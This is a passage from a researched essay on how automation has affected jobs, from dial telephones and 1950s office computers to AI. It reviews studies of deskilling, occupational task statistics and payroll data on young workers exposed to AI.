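The Women's Bureau of the Department of Labor published a smaller survey between censuses, in 1933. It covered 78 displaced operators in two cities, a year after they had lost their jobs. According to Feigenbaum and Gross's summary, 18 were back with the telephone company, some in other cities, and 33 worked elsewhere, including ten in shops, eight in offices and seven at private switchboards. The other 27 apparently had no job. Many of those with jobs had been unemployed for a time and now earned less.

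### Marriage, turnover and a single employer

Most operators would have left the switchboard within ten years anyway. About 70% of the unmarried women in the linked sample, which includes both operators and neighbours, had married by the next census, and only 41% of the whole sample were still working. The average effects understate the harm to operators who wanted to stay, because they include many women for whom the conversion to dial service made little difference. There is weak evidence that conversion led some single operators over 25 to marry, and no evidence that it did so for younger women.

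High turnover alone could have covered most of the job cuts when AT&T mechanized an exchange. Preparing an exchange took two or three years, and the company used temporary operators in the last months. If 40% of the permanent operators left each year and were not replaced, a staff of 100 would fall to 22 in three years. AT&T's engineers had predicted in 1917 that the machines would reduce the number of operators needed by 70% to 80%. But turnover was probably highest among recent recruits, so the women who remained would have been those who had made a career of the job. This fits with the heavier losses among older operators.

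These women also had fewer potential employers for their skill than compositors or Morse operators did, because in most cities AT&T was the only telephone company. Feigenbaum and Gross found that former operators, especially those over 20, were more likely to have moved away if their city converted, perhaps to exchanges that still needed them.

### Why other employers hired more women

Feigenbaum and Gross tested several explanations for the steady employment of entrants, including that young women accepted lower wages. The census first recorded wages in 1940, so they could only compare cities at one date, using 72 conversions between 1938 and 1940. They found no clear fall in pay, but their margin of error allows for a change of 10% in either direction.

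Another possibility is that would-be operators pushed other people out of jobs. If so, young white women's share of the growing occupations should have risen, but in the 2024 study it did not. In the 2022 version, however, the share of non-white American-born women who worked in restaurants fell by 0.33 percentage points after conversion, from an average of about 1%. This estimate is barely significant at the 10% level and could be due to chance. If the effect is real, some of the harm from the switch to dial fell on Black women, whom AT&T had never allowed to be operators.

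The dial itself does not seem to have created the new jobs. It saved only an estimated 2.4 seconds a call, or about an hour and a half a year for each business telephone, and telephone charges usually went up. The number of electricians, car mechanics and lorry drivers did not change when cities switched to dial, so the spread of electricity and motor vehicles probably did not coincide with the switch and mask the loss of operators' jobs.

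The remaining explanation is new demand from other employers, which Feigenbaum and Gross favour and which fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory of new tasks. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. A doctor, for example, might hire a stenographer to take notes on patients. According to the 2022 version, newspaper issues carrying help-wanted advertisements for typists and waitresses also became about 20% more common after conversion, but those carrying advertisements for secretaries or stenographers did not increase.

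This is plausible for offices, but restaurants accounted for more of the growth, and Feigenbaum and Gross found no comparable spread to new industries there. Restaurants may have needed more staff, or they may have hired more because the telephone company no longer competed for the same young women. Under the second explanation, wages would normally have fallen, and the census data are too imprecise to rule that out.

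The timing also helped. The share of American women working outside farming who had white-collar jobs rose from about 20% in 1900 to nearly 50% by 1950, and the loss of operators' jobs was small compared with that growth. Newspapers reported the plans in advance, so young women could learn to type before they looked for a job.

### Cities where employment did not recover

The estimated effect of conversion varied widely between cities. In the 2022 version, Feigenbaum and Gross divided cities into quarters, first by manufacturing's share of employment in 1910 and then by how far retail sales fell in the Depression. The table sums their estimates to show the effect, in percentage points, of conversion on the share of young white American-born women in work.

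| Quarter of cities | By manufacturing | By severity of the Depression |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | +2.0 | +1.5 |
| Second | −0.3 | +0.9 |
| Third | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Highest | −0.6 | −2.0 |

Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that manufacturing cities created fewer jobs for young women because factories mostly employed men. In the most industrial quarter of cities, the fall of 0.6 points is about what one would expect if nothing replaced the operators' jobs. But the other two quarters with substantial manufacturing did only slightly better. Most of the contrast comes from the least industrial cities, where employment rose by more than the dial could easily explain.

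The Depression results are clearer, with employment doing worse at each step. They suggest that entrants depended on other employers being able to hire. However, the size of the fall in the worst-hit cities calls for caution. At 2.0 points, it is about three times the average loss of operator jobs, so the dial can hardly have caused all of it directly. Shops and restaurants in those cities were also losing customers, and some of the young women they let go had probably never wanted to be operators.

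## Workplace studies: what operating and maintaining machines requires

Census returns show that telephone companies employed more mechanics after dial telephones were introduced, but they don't show what the mechanics needed to know. In the 1950s, American researchers went into automated factories and offices to find out what the new jobs involved.

### Skill in automated factories

James Bright, a professor at Harvard Business School, studied thirteen of the most advanced production systems in American industry for *Automation and Management* (1958). He ranked their machinery on a scale of seventeen levels. At level 1 people use only their hands, and at level 4 they guide a powered tool. At level 5 the machine runs a fixed cycle. From level 9 it measures the work, and at the top levels it corrects its own performance or adjusts before a problem occurs. A production line usually combined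 machines of several levels.

Bright found that the skill operators needed rose up to about level 4 on his scale of mechanization and then fell. Someone turning metal on a hand-guided lathe has to judge the speed and depth of each cut. If the lathe runs a fixed cycle, the operator loads it, starts it and watches for trouble. A lathe that measures and corrects its own cuts leaves the operator even less to do.

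Bright found that maintenance jobs required much less extra skill than people commonly assumed, so they did less to make up for the skill lost in other jobs. Some plants needed more highly skilled maintenance workers, especially electricians, but in a few plants the maintenance staff needed less skill than before. The loss of skill could also affect pay. In *Automation and Job Evaluation Techniques*, Unterberger quotes Bright's warning that a fair assessment would often value the automated job below the one it replaced.

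Louis Davis, who wrote about job design, was more hopeful in 1962. According to a summary by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1964), he thought operators' jobs varied too much under automation to compare their skills directly, but he argued that automation gave operators more responsibility and a view of the whole process, and that maintenance would require more skill. He and Bright may both be right about operators. A person in charge of an expensive plant can have great responsibility and little to do with their hands, so whether the job takes more skill depends partly on whether responsibility counts as skill. Bright's evidence on maintenance is stronger because he reported on actual plants, whereas Davis was forecasting.

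Managers also had some choice about what the new jobs contained. Killingsworth (1962), in *Industrial Relations and Automation*, observed that automation more often took away parts of several jobs than eliminated a whole job. Managers could then combine the remaining parts into new jobs.

### Computers in twenty offices

The best counts of who got the new jobs come from offices. *Adjustments to the Introduction of Office Automation* (Weinberg, 1960), a Bureau of Labor Statistics study, covers 20 large private offices. Between 1954 and 1956, each installed a computer system that cost over $1 million to buy or $25,000 a month to rent. All but one already used punched-card machines, so the computers replaced older machines as well as clerks' work. One manufacturer had needed five days to prepare pay for 2,000 employees, but with the computer it could prepare pay for 4,000 in two days.

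Eighteen of the offices had records for the 2,808 people in the units whose work the computer took over. The table compares their jobs six months before the installation with their situation a year after it.

| Situation a year later | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same position | 1,498 | 53% |
| Different position in the same unit | 552 | 20% |
| Moved to another unit, other than the computer unit | 279 | 10% |
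| Moved to the computer unit | 52 | 2% |
| Quit | 328 | 12% |
| Retired, died, took leave or were dismissed | 90 | 3% |
| Laid off | 9 | 0.3% |

Employment in these units fell by about 25%, or roughly 700 jobs, with hardly any layoffs. Companies took nearly three years on average to prepare for a computer, and they used that time to leave vacancies unfilled. Many of those who quit were young women, and Weinberg presumed they were leaving to become housewives.

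The 20 offices created 915 computer posts: 637 in planning and programming, 209 in operating the equipment and 69 in management. The 52 people from the affected units filled only about 6% of these posts. Companies hired 173 people from outside and found the rest elsewhere in the office. The new staff were very different from the clerks whose work the computer took over.

| | Affected units | Computer posts |
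|---|---|---|
| Women | 53% | 11% |
| Aged 45 or over | 23% | 10% |
| College graduates | 7% | 42% |

The largest group of programmers came from accounting and similar professional work. The people who ran printers and other auxiliary equipment had more modest backgrounds, and half had previously operated tabulating or keyboard machines. The General Services Administration, which manages federal property and supplies, described a similar experience in evidence to a 1962 hearing, published in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Use of Electronic Data Processing Equipment*. It reported good results from training punched-card machine operators to run computers, but less success with programmers and analysts.

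More clerks may have been able to learn programming than the few who did. The formal course usually lasted four or five weeks, although months of practice on the job often followed. Managers told Weinberg that they preferred people between 25 and 45, and that women left too often and could not easily work late shifts. Some qualified older employees were reluctant to apply. At one company, after a long dispute, the union got programming posts filled under its promotion and seniority rules, and the people chosen proved well qualified. This is only one company, but it suggests that managers elsewhere may have overlooked capable staff.

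### How much of the new work was keypunching

The 915 posts do not include keypunch operators, who typed information onto cards for the machines, so the count makes computer work look more skilled than it was. In the affected units, 447 people did keypunching or similar keyboard work before the computer, and about 390 of the original staff did such work a year after it arrived. If all 390 were preparing data for the computer, programmers and planners made up about half of the people working with it, not 70%.

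These figures follow the original employees and leave out anyone hired later, so the number of new keypunch jobs is unknown. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the Department of Labor was predicting by 1963 that machines able to read printed characters would greatly reduce keypunch employment after 1968.

### Government offices

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Impact of Automation* (1960) describes two conversions at the US Treasury, the first in the payment and checking of government cheques. Between the financial years 1956 and 1959, the number of cheques rose by 14%, but the staff handling them fell from 1,552 to 803. Of 755 affected employees in two of the agencies, 31 moved to the new computer unit, more than ten times as many moved to other government work, and only a few lost their jobs.

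The second conversion, of savings bond accounts, went much worse for the staff. The Treasury moved the work from New York and Chicago to a new computer centre hundreds of miles away in Parkersburg, West Virginia, where many people were looking for work. Few of the 889 affected employees were willing to move. The Treasury laid off 318 of them and hired all 458 people it needed in Parkersburg locally. Officials found little demand in New York and Chicago for people who could file alphabetically or punch cards.

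The Internal Revenue Service planned to avoid such layoffs. In August 1959 its commissioner told employees that most, if not all, of the cuts should come from people leaving voluntarily. Riche and Alliston studied the first stage of the changeover, in the Atlanta region, in *Impact of office automation in the Internal Revenue Service* (1963). They interviewed employees and union officials as well as managers, while Weinberg did not collect employees' views.

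Maintenance accounted for very few federal computer jobs. A survey of 236 federal installations in March 1958 found 3,742 people in the main computer occupations. About 64% were analysts and programmers and 26% were operators, but only 83 people, or 2%, were electronic technicians. Manufacturers probably did much of the maintenance, since agencies rented many of their machines, and the survey would not have counted the manufacturers' technicians.

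### New posts for each post lost

Few studies count both the jobs a machine removed and the jobs it created. The table shows the computer figures alongside those for New York typesetters and the news agencies' telegraph operators.

| Case | Old posts lost or affected | New posts | New posts per old post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linotypes in fifteen New York offices, by 1895 | 850–950 | 300–400 operators | About 0.4 |
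| Printer telegraphs at news agencies, 1922–1931 | 963 | 268 operators | 0.3 |
| Computers in private offices, mid-1950s | About 700 | 915 programmers, operators and managers | About 1.3 |
| Treasury savings bonds, 1957–1958 | 889 | 458, of unspecified kinds | 0.5 |

The private offices seem to have created more jobs than they lost, but the ratio of new jobs to lost ones is probably a little too high, because the new jobs come from 20 offices and the lost ones from 18. More importantly, the programmers were preparing to move other work to the computer, and the clerks who did that work were not yet in the count. The ratio would have fallen as the machines took over more of the office work.

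If the comparison includes only operators, the offices had 209 new posts for about 700 lost, or 0.3 new posts for each one lost. That is close to the figures for the Linotype and the printer telegraph. The computer differed from those machines because a large amount of design work continued after a company had bought it. A Linotype arrived ready to set any text, but somebody had to write a new computer program for each kind of office work.

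Jobs that were never created are harder to count. Total employment at 17 of the offices grew by 7% between December 1953 and December 1957, while clerical employment nationally grew by 15%. Weinberg suggests that computers slowed the growth of office work. But these offices averaged about 4,000 employees, so they would have needed roughly 5,000 more jobs to match the national rate. That is far more than the number of people whose work computers had taken over, so other causes must explain much of the gap.

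### What the choice of workplaces hides

Bright chose advanced factories, and the offices in the 1960 study were large, prosperous and mostly in growing industries. A big office with plenty of vacancies could easily move a clerk to another job. When business later shrank at one of the companies, it laid off some of the people whose work the computer now did. The figures don't include these layoffs, which came too late, at the end of 1958. The records also don't show what happened to the 328 people who quit.

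Studies like these are good evidence of what a job involved and how managers filled it, but much weaker evidence of how often this happened elsewhere. For a later study of insurance, the Bureau of Labor Statistics sent questionnaires to over 400 companies that employed nearly 90% of the industry's workers. Its results are far more representative, though researchers cannot observe how people do their work from a postal survey.

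### Braverman's argument

Harry Braverman, a coppersmith who became a publisher, used Bright's findings in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He started from the fact that an employer buys workers' time, not a fixed amount of work, and so gains by controlling how they use it. Managers following Frederick Taylor's "scientific management" studied what skilled workers knew, moved the planning into an office and gave the workers detailed instructions. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution. A few people design the work, and most carry it out for less pay because they need less training. Machines strengthen the separation because their designers decide the order and pace of the work in advance.

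Braverman saw the same division in computer offices, with analysts and programmers at the top and keypunch operators at the bottom. In the 1960 figures, a typical computer unit had 29 people in an office of thousands, and few of them came from routine clerical work, which supports his view of who did the designing. His argument also fits Atack and colleagues' finding that deskilling had more to do with the division of labour than with powered machinery. It fits a 1962 survey of 500 plants too, summarised by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, in which new work methods eliminated more jobs than new equipment did.

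But there is little sign that the clerks who stayed moved to less skilled jobs. Only about 1% of them went down a grade, and nearly a third went up, although some of those promotions would have happened anyway. Grades are an imperfect measure of skill, because a company can give a clerk simpler work without changing the clerk's grade.

Critics of Braverman object that he compared modern work with craftsmen's work, when many people had been farm labourers or servants. Others argue that employers do not always want such close control and cannot always get it. Andrew Friedman, in *Industry and Labour* (1977), pointed out that employers often keep workers' cooperation by giving them some freedom. Indian weavers and New York printers also managed for decades to resist their employers' plans.

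In another reply, *Deciphering Prometheus* (1983), Kenneth Spenner separated two meanings of "skill", the complexity of a job and the worker's freedom to decide how to do it. A job can become more complex while the worker loses control over it. The average skill level can also rise while many individual jobs lose skill, if skilled occupations grow faster than others. Davis expected this to happen because automation would require more professionals. Braverman's account of who designs the work therefore holds up better than his broader claim that work as a whole was losing skill.

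### Bainbridge and the problem of watching

Bright had described an operator with less and less to do. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short article mainly about industrial plants and aircraft, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this could be dangerous. Designers automate the parts of a job they understand well enough to specify and leave the rest to the operator, who must also watch the machine and take over if it fails.

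Bainbridge saw several problems with having operators monitor an automatic controller and step in when it fails. People are bad at watching for something that rarely happens, and their attention fades within about half an hour. The controller may also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. When the operator finally has to step in, the situation is likely to be unusual and urgent, and the operator needs to know what the plant has been doing. But physical skills deteriorate without use, and people recall knowledge more slowly if they seldom need it.

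Suppose an operator used to control a process by hand for 2,000 hours a year, and a new machine now handles all but two of them. Those two hours, probably the most difficult of the year, are the operator's only practice. A more reliable machine would make each failure harder to deal with, because the operator would have had even less practice.

Bainbridge noted that the early automated plants depended on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that their successors would lack that experience. She suggested letting operators take manual control briefly on each shift, or training them on simulators, though simulators cannot reproduce unforeseen faults. The most successful automation might therefore need the largest investment in training.

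Supervising a machine can require as much knowledge as doing the work, but supervisors no longer get the practice on the job that keeps that knowledge fresh. Employers could use another machine to monitor the first, as some now do with AI, but a person would still have to take over if both failed.

### Measured loss of skill with AI

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of loss among doctors. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

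Before the AI system arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it arrived, when they worked without it, they found one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

The doctors may have come to rely on the marks and searched less carefully without them. But the study did not assign doctors at random to use AI, and other things changed at the same time. The centres did about 1,380 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with and without AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to forget how to recognise a growth. A change in attention seems more likely than a loss of knowledge, though either could harm a patient.

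In a randomised experiment on learning, Shen and Tamkin (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026) asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library they had not used before. Half could use an AI assistant. In a test afterwards without AI, that group scored an average of 50%, against 67% for the others, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished the tasks only slightly faster, and that difference could have been due to chance.

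These developers had failed to gain a skill rather than lost one, which is closer to Bainbridge's concern about the operators who come later. Finding errors is also the main skill a person needs to supervise an AI programmer. The developers took the test soon after a single session, so it cannot show whether the gap would last. Those who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score better than those who had it write the code, but the developers chose how to use it, and the more curious ones might have learned more anyway.

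## Occupational statistics: what disappears and what is added

Studies of offices and factories cover a few workplaces at a time, but national statistics cover every occupation and can show which kinds of work shrank as computers spread and which grew. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, used these statistics to follow the tasks in American jobs over nearly forty years.

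### Routine work from 1960 to 1998

The ratings came from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a government reference work for employment offices. Its examiners visited workplaces and scored more than 12,000 narrowly defined occupations on 44 scales, such as training time and physical demands. Autor and colleagues chose one scale for each of five kinds of task and averaged the scores over about 450 broader census occupations. They used census and survey data to work out how many people held each job. Because the scales had no natural units, they converted the scores to percentile ranks, with the 1960 average set at 50.

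| Kind of task | Example | Scale used | 1960 | 1970 | 1990 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-routine analytic | Medical diagnosis | Mathematics required | 50.0 | 51.9 | 56.2 | 58.7 |
| Non-routine interactive | Managing others | Direction, control and planning | 50.0 | 50.7 | 58.6 | 62.2 |
| Routine cognitive | Record-keeping | Working to set limits, tolerances or standards | 50.0 | 53.1 | 48.3 | 44.4 |
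| Routine manual | Repetitive assembly | Finger dexterity | 50.0 | 53.5 | 52.3 | 49.2 |
| Non-routine manual | Truck driving | Eye, hand and foot coordination | 50.0 | 46.2 | 41.8 | 41.3 |

Both kinds of routine work grew in the 1960s and later declined. The decline in routine cognitive work was much steeper for women, whose average fell from 58.2 in 1970 to 41.6 in 1998, while men's fell from 50.8 to 46.6. When dial telephones replaced switchboard operators, many young women became typists and secretaries instead, and computers began to take over that work a generation or two later.

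Industries that had relied most on routine work in 1960 later bought the most computers. If routine work made up ten percentage points more of one industry's work than another's, that industry ranked about 19 percentiles higher in computer use by 1997. From the 1970s on, industries that computerised faster also moved away from routine tasks faster. This link did not exist in the 1960s, which makes computers a more likely cause than some older trend.

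The evidence has weak points, though. The routine share explains only a tenth of the variation in computer use between industries. Finger dexterity is also an odd measure of routine work, since surgeons need it as much as assemblers do. When Autor and colleagues replaced their single scale for routine cognitive work with a mixture of several, the link with computers was clear only in the 1990s. Bessen (2016) also points out in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* that employers can send routine jobs abroad or to contractors more easily than other jobs.

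Bookkeepers, cashiers and telephone operators did much of their routine work quickly and accurately, but computers still took it over because it followed explicit rules. People kept tasks such as reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque or driving through city traffic, which most adults find easy but nobody could program a computer to do in 2003. This contradicts the order claim if "least efficient" means slow or unskilful. The claim holds only as a comparison with the machine. The price of computing power had fallen more than a trillionfold, so even an excellent clerk was expensive by comparison. The boundary between the two kinds of task was also specific to that period, because a machine that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to write the rules.

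Employment in middle-paid jobs once grew more slowly than in low-paid or highly paid ones, and economists blamed computers because many routine jobs paid middling wages. That pattern has since ended, and Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) find that low-paid and middle-paid occupations have both lost share of employment to highly paid ones. Retail sales employment fell by a quarter in a decade, while the share of jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics has grown by more than half since 2010.

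### One occupation out of 271

An occupation can lose many of its tasks and still exist. Bessen traced the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census to 2010. Only one, elevator operator, had disappeared largely because of automation. Others had gone because people stopped wanting the service, as with boarding-house keepers, or because the technology became obsolete, as with telegraph operators. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* lists 32 occupations in the first group and five in the second. On those figures, more than 230 survived in some form.

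This is good evidence for the stages claim, but a census category can survive after most of its jobs have gone. Telephone operators, for example, still had one in 2010. Telegraph operators might count as a second case of automation, since the printer telegraph had taken over receiving long before the telegram went out of use.

Bessen argues more broadly that employment can hold steady or even rise when automation is partial, but not when it is complete. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a model of how workers divide their time. If a technology takes over all of an occupation's tasks, as automatic switching did for many telephone operators, demand for labour falls sharply. If it takes over only a few, workers can spend the time saved on their other tasks, and demand may fall little or even rise.

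Between 1980 and 2013, American occupations that used computers more also grew faster. Average computer use was associated with about 1.7% more growth a year. But an occupation grew more slowly when other workers in the same industry used computers. After allowing for this, Bessen estimates a net gain of only 0.45% a year. Both effects appeared in publishing in the 1980s, when desktop publishing software let graphic designers compose pages themselves, and publishers employed more designers and fewer typesetters as a result.

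The same example shows a problem with treating computer use as a measure of automation. Designers used the software that took over the typesetters' tasks. A growing occupation with many computer users may therefore have taken work from another occupation, rather than grown despite losing its own tasks to a machine.

### Cloth, steel, cars and cash

The effect of automation on employment can reverse over longer periods. Bessen's *Automation and Jobs* follows the American textile, steel and car industries over two centuries. Employment in these industries rose along with productivity for a long time, then fell as productivity kept rising. For example, the number of weavers grew during the nineteenth century even though the amount of cloth produced per hour of work rose fiftyfold.

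Bessen attributes the shift from rising to falling employment to a fall in the elasticity of demand. When cloth gets cheaper, a family buys many more clothes if it has few, but not if its wardrobes are already full. This explanation fits the rise well, but the fall may also have other causes, since imports took work from American factories, including textile factories.

Bank tellers are the most familiar example of an occupation that grew while machines took over part of its work. Cash machines took over much of the tellers' cash handling, which made branches cheaper to run, and banks opened more branches. If a branch that had needed ten tellers now needs seven, banks must open 43% more branches to employ the same number. Bessen calculated that the number of full-time-equivalent tellers had grown by 2% a year since 2000.

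The growth in teller jobs did not last. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 600,000 in 2008 and only about 350,000 in 2023. The decline had already begun in its figures when Bessen published his paper, although his full-time equivalents came from a different survey. The most likely reason is online and mobile banking. Customers who used cash machines often still visited the branch for other business, but those who bank by phone have little reason to go. Cash machines did not eliminate tellers, contrary to expectations, but the years of growth were a poor guide to later employment.

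### Which tasks the machine takes

Employment in routine occupations shrank, but hourly pay in them, adjusted for inflation, did not fall consistently. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that the effect depends on whether machines take the simpler or the more expert tasks in a job. Their main example is two clerical occupations that both involved a lot of routine work in 1980.

| Occupation | Number in 1980 | Number in 2018 | Change | Pay in 1980 | Pay in 2018 | Change |
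|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Computers took over accounting clerks' basic bookkeeping and left them the problems that required training to solve. Inventory clerks lost some of their more demanding work, such as computing prices and checking stock against specifications. They kept counting and weighing goods and stocking shelves, work that most people can learn quickly.

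Autor and Thompson use "expertise" to mean the ability to do a particular task, which raises pay when few people have it. In a lecture on the same work, *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?* (2024), they compared school crossing guards, who earned a median of $36,370 a year, with air traffic controllers, who earned $137,380. Both keep traffic from colliding, but far fewer people can do the controllers' job.

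The model has two main rules. A worker with more expertise can do every task that a worker with less can do, but not the reverse. A worker must also do every task in a job that machines don't do, so the hardest remaining task determines who can enter the job.

The model ranks expert tasks from 0 to 1, and machines do all of them up to a level *I*. A job whose hardest task is at level *h* also includes some simple tasks that no machine can do. The machines' share of the job is

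(the smaller of *h* and *I*) / (*h* + θ(1 − *h*)),

where θ sets how many simple tasks there are. Suppose θ is 2 and *I* rises from 0.3 to 0.5. In a job with *h* = 0.8, the machines' share rises from 25% to 42%. Workers still need expertise of 0.8 to enter, and each of them now produces more, so pay goes up. In a job with *h* = 0.4, the machines' share rises only from 19% to 25%, but they now do all its expert tasks. Anybody can do the rest, so newcomers arrive and pay falls.

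This version of the model assumes that machines take the least expert tasks first, so it cannot be evidence that they do. Autor and Thompson say that the general structure would allow any order.

### Testing the expertise model

Autor and Thompson measured expertise from the words in job descriptions, rather than judging each task themselves. Specialists use words that are rare elsewhere and appear in only a few subjects. "Luminance", for instance, is nearly a thousand times rarer than "color". They compared the tasks listed for 303 occupations in the 1977 *Dictionary* with those in its 2018 successor, and calculated how much expertise each occupation had gained or lost. Without a correction, the method would treat "mop" as an expert word, and it gives executives low scores because their listed duties are vague, such as "improve efficiency".

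When an occupation's expertise rose by a tenth of a standard deviation in a decade, its pay rose by about 1.8% and its employment fell by about 5%, relative to similar occupations. By contrast, an occupation that gained 10% more tasks had about 3% higher pay and 14% more employment. These results support the model's distinction between how many tasks a job has and how hard they are. But changes in expertise alone explain only 2 to 4% of the variation in pay and employment growth. Autor and Thompson also accept another explanation for the loss of accounting clerks, which is that companies needed only so much bookkeeping.

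A more direct test used routine tasks, which fell from half of all listed tasks in 1977 to a third in 2018. As the model predicts, pay tended to fall in occupations where the routine tasks had been the expert ones and to rise where they had been the simple ones. Employment moved clearly in the opposite direction from pay only after Autor and Thompson left out four occupations that had shrunk dramatically: telephone operators, office machine operators, lathe operators and textile machine operators. The test also excluded typists and bank tellers because all their 1977 tasks counted as routine, which left nothing to measure.

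The model therefore works best for occupations that keep a substantial set of tasks, and is least informative about trades that machines almost eliminated. Its pay predictions fit both the Linotype, which took over simpler tasks and raised printers' hourly pay, and the printer telegraph, which made an expert skill unnecessary and lowered operators' pay. But the model also predicts that employment rises when a job becomes easier to enter, and employment at the news agencies fell. Demand for news did not grow nearly enough to offset the labour saved.

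Some early evidence on AI comes from Klein Teeselink and Carey's study of job postings in 39 countries, cited in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026). In the two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, advertised pay rose slightly more for jobs in which AI could do the lower-skilled tasks.

### New job titles since 1940

The statistics also record new kinds of work. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) used successive editions of the Census Bureau's index of job titles to identify when new titles appeared. They found that about 60% of workers are now in job specialties introduced since 1940.

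*60% of today's workers are employed in occupations that didn't exist* (2024), a chart of this result by the investment firm Apollo, calls these specialties occupations, which makes the change sound larger than it was. One census occupation covers many job titles, so a new kind of engineer adds a title to the index while engineering remains the same occupation. Most workers can therefore have new kinds of job even though most of the occupations of 1950 survive.

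Between 1940 and 1980, new work appeared mainly in middle-paid production and clerical occupations. Since 1980 it has appeared mainly in highly paid professional occupations and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. People without a degree could therefore find new middle-paid work more easily before 1980 than after.

New job titles appeared more often where inventions made an occupation's output more useful or where demand for it grew. Inventions that automated an occupation's tasks slowed the appearance of new titles. *New Frontiers* also finds that automation has reduced demand for labour more strongly over the last four decades than before, while the effect of inventions that raise demand has not grown. This agrees with Acemoglu and Restrepo's view that displacement has sped up relative to the creation of new tasks.

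New work also tends to pay more than existing work. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, which summarises a 2026 study by the same economists, attributes the higher pay to the scarcity of the expertise that new work requires. Government can also encourage new work. Factory construction during the Second World War seems to have helped local people into better-paid jobs that required more expertise.

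Operating, designing and maintaining machines was only part of the work that was added. Autor and Thompson found that 77% of the new tasks in job descriptions mainly involved abstract work such as analysis or management. Photographers now edit digital images and online merchants decide where to list products, both using machines. But acupuncturists' new tasks included burning herbs near a patient's skin, which involves no machine.

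### What the totals hide

Employment counts miss changes in the work done under the same job title. In 1976 a government careers handbook described secretaries as people who typed, took shorthand and dealt with callers. By 2000 it said that many trained new staff and did research on the internet. Autor and colleagues compared the 1977 and 1991 ratings of the same occupations to measure how common such changes were. They estimated that almost 40% of computers' contribution to demand for college-educated workers between 1980 and 1998 came from changes within occupations.

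The people in an occupation can also change while its title stays the same. The average inventory clerk earned $14.30 an hour in 1980 and $12.43 in 2018, when there were 275 clerks for every 100 in 1980. If the original 100 had all stayed at their old pay and the 175 newcomers had earned about $11.36, the average would still have fallen to $12.43. Few clerks would have stayed for 38 years, but the example shows that average pay can fall without anyone taking a pay cut. Autor and Thompson tried to separate changes in pay from changes in who held the jobs, but their data were not precise enough.

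The totals also don't show where people went. If 1,000 typesetters lose their jobs and publishers hire 1,000 graphic designers, the figures are the same whether all of the typesetters retrained or none did. Similarly, the number of telephone operators rose between 1920 and 1940, so the totals don't show the losses among incumbent operators that Feigenbaum and Gross found in the linked censuses.

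## Payroll records, surveys and output data: AI in knowledge work

Payroll records give each worker's age and job month by month, so they show more than occupational totals do about who lost work and who was never hired. Economists have used them to follow American and Danish workers since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

### Young workers in American payrolls

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with over 26 million American workers. They follow full-time staff at a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026, a sample of 3.5 to 5 million people each month. They rank occupations by how far a language model could help with or take over their tasks, as rated by GPT-4, and divide them into five groups. The most exposed occupations include software development and customer service.

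Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. If their number had grown as fast in the exposed jobs as in the other three groups, there would have been 110 in June 2026 for every 100 in November 2022. There were 89, which is 19% fewer. The same calculation on data to July 2025 gave 15%, so the gap has grown.

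Experienced workers saw no similar change. Employment in the two most exposed groups rose by about 10% among people aged 35 to 49, and employment in the whole sample rose by 6%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore see no general loss of jobs to AI.

The gap among young workers comes from hiring. Since 2022, firms have hired fewer people and lost fewer, at every age. Young people's departure rate fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. However, a Californian study by Hyman and colleagues, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in exposed work.

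When machines replaced telephone operators, the change mainly harmed women already working at the switchboard, while entrants as a group found other work. In the ADP payroll records, existing workers have kept their jobs, but entrants have found fewer openings. This is closer to what happened in offices that bought computers in the 1950s, which cut clerical work mostly by leaving vacancies unfilled.

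Payroll records only partly show whether today's entrants have found other work. Employment at these firms fell by 2% among people aged 22 to 25, while it rose in every older group. Jobs exposed to AI made up about 57% of the younger group's employment in 2022. Their decline took about six percentage points off the group's total employment, and growth in less exposed jobs added back about four. The records can't show whether a graduate who would once have become a programmer is now a waiter, a student or unemployed.

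### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Either could have hurt the same young people. To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared growth across several hundred occupations and controlled for other differences between them. The table shows, in percentage points, how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth.

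| Allowing for | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of college graduates | 9.1 | 5.9 |
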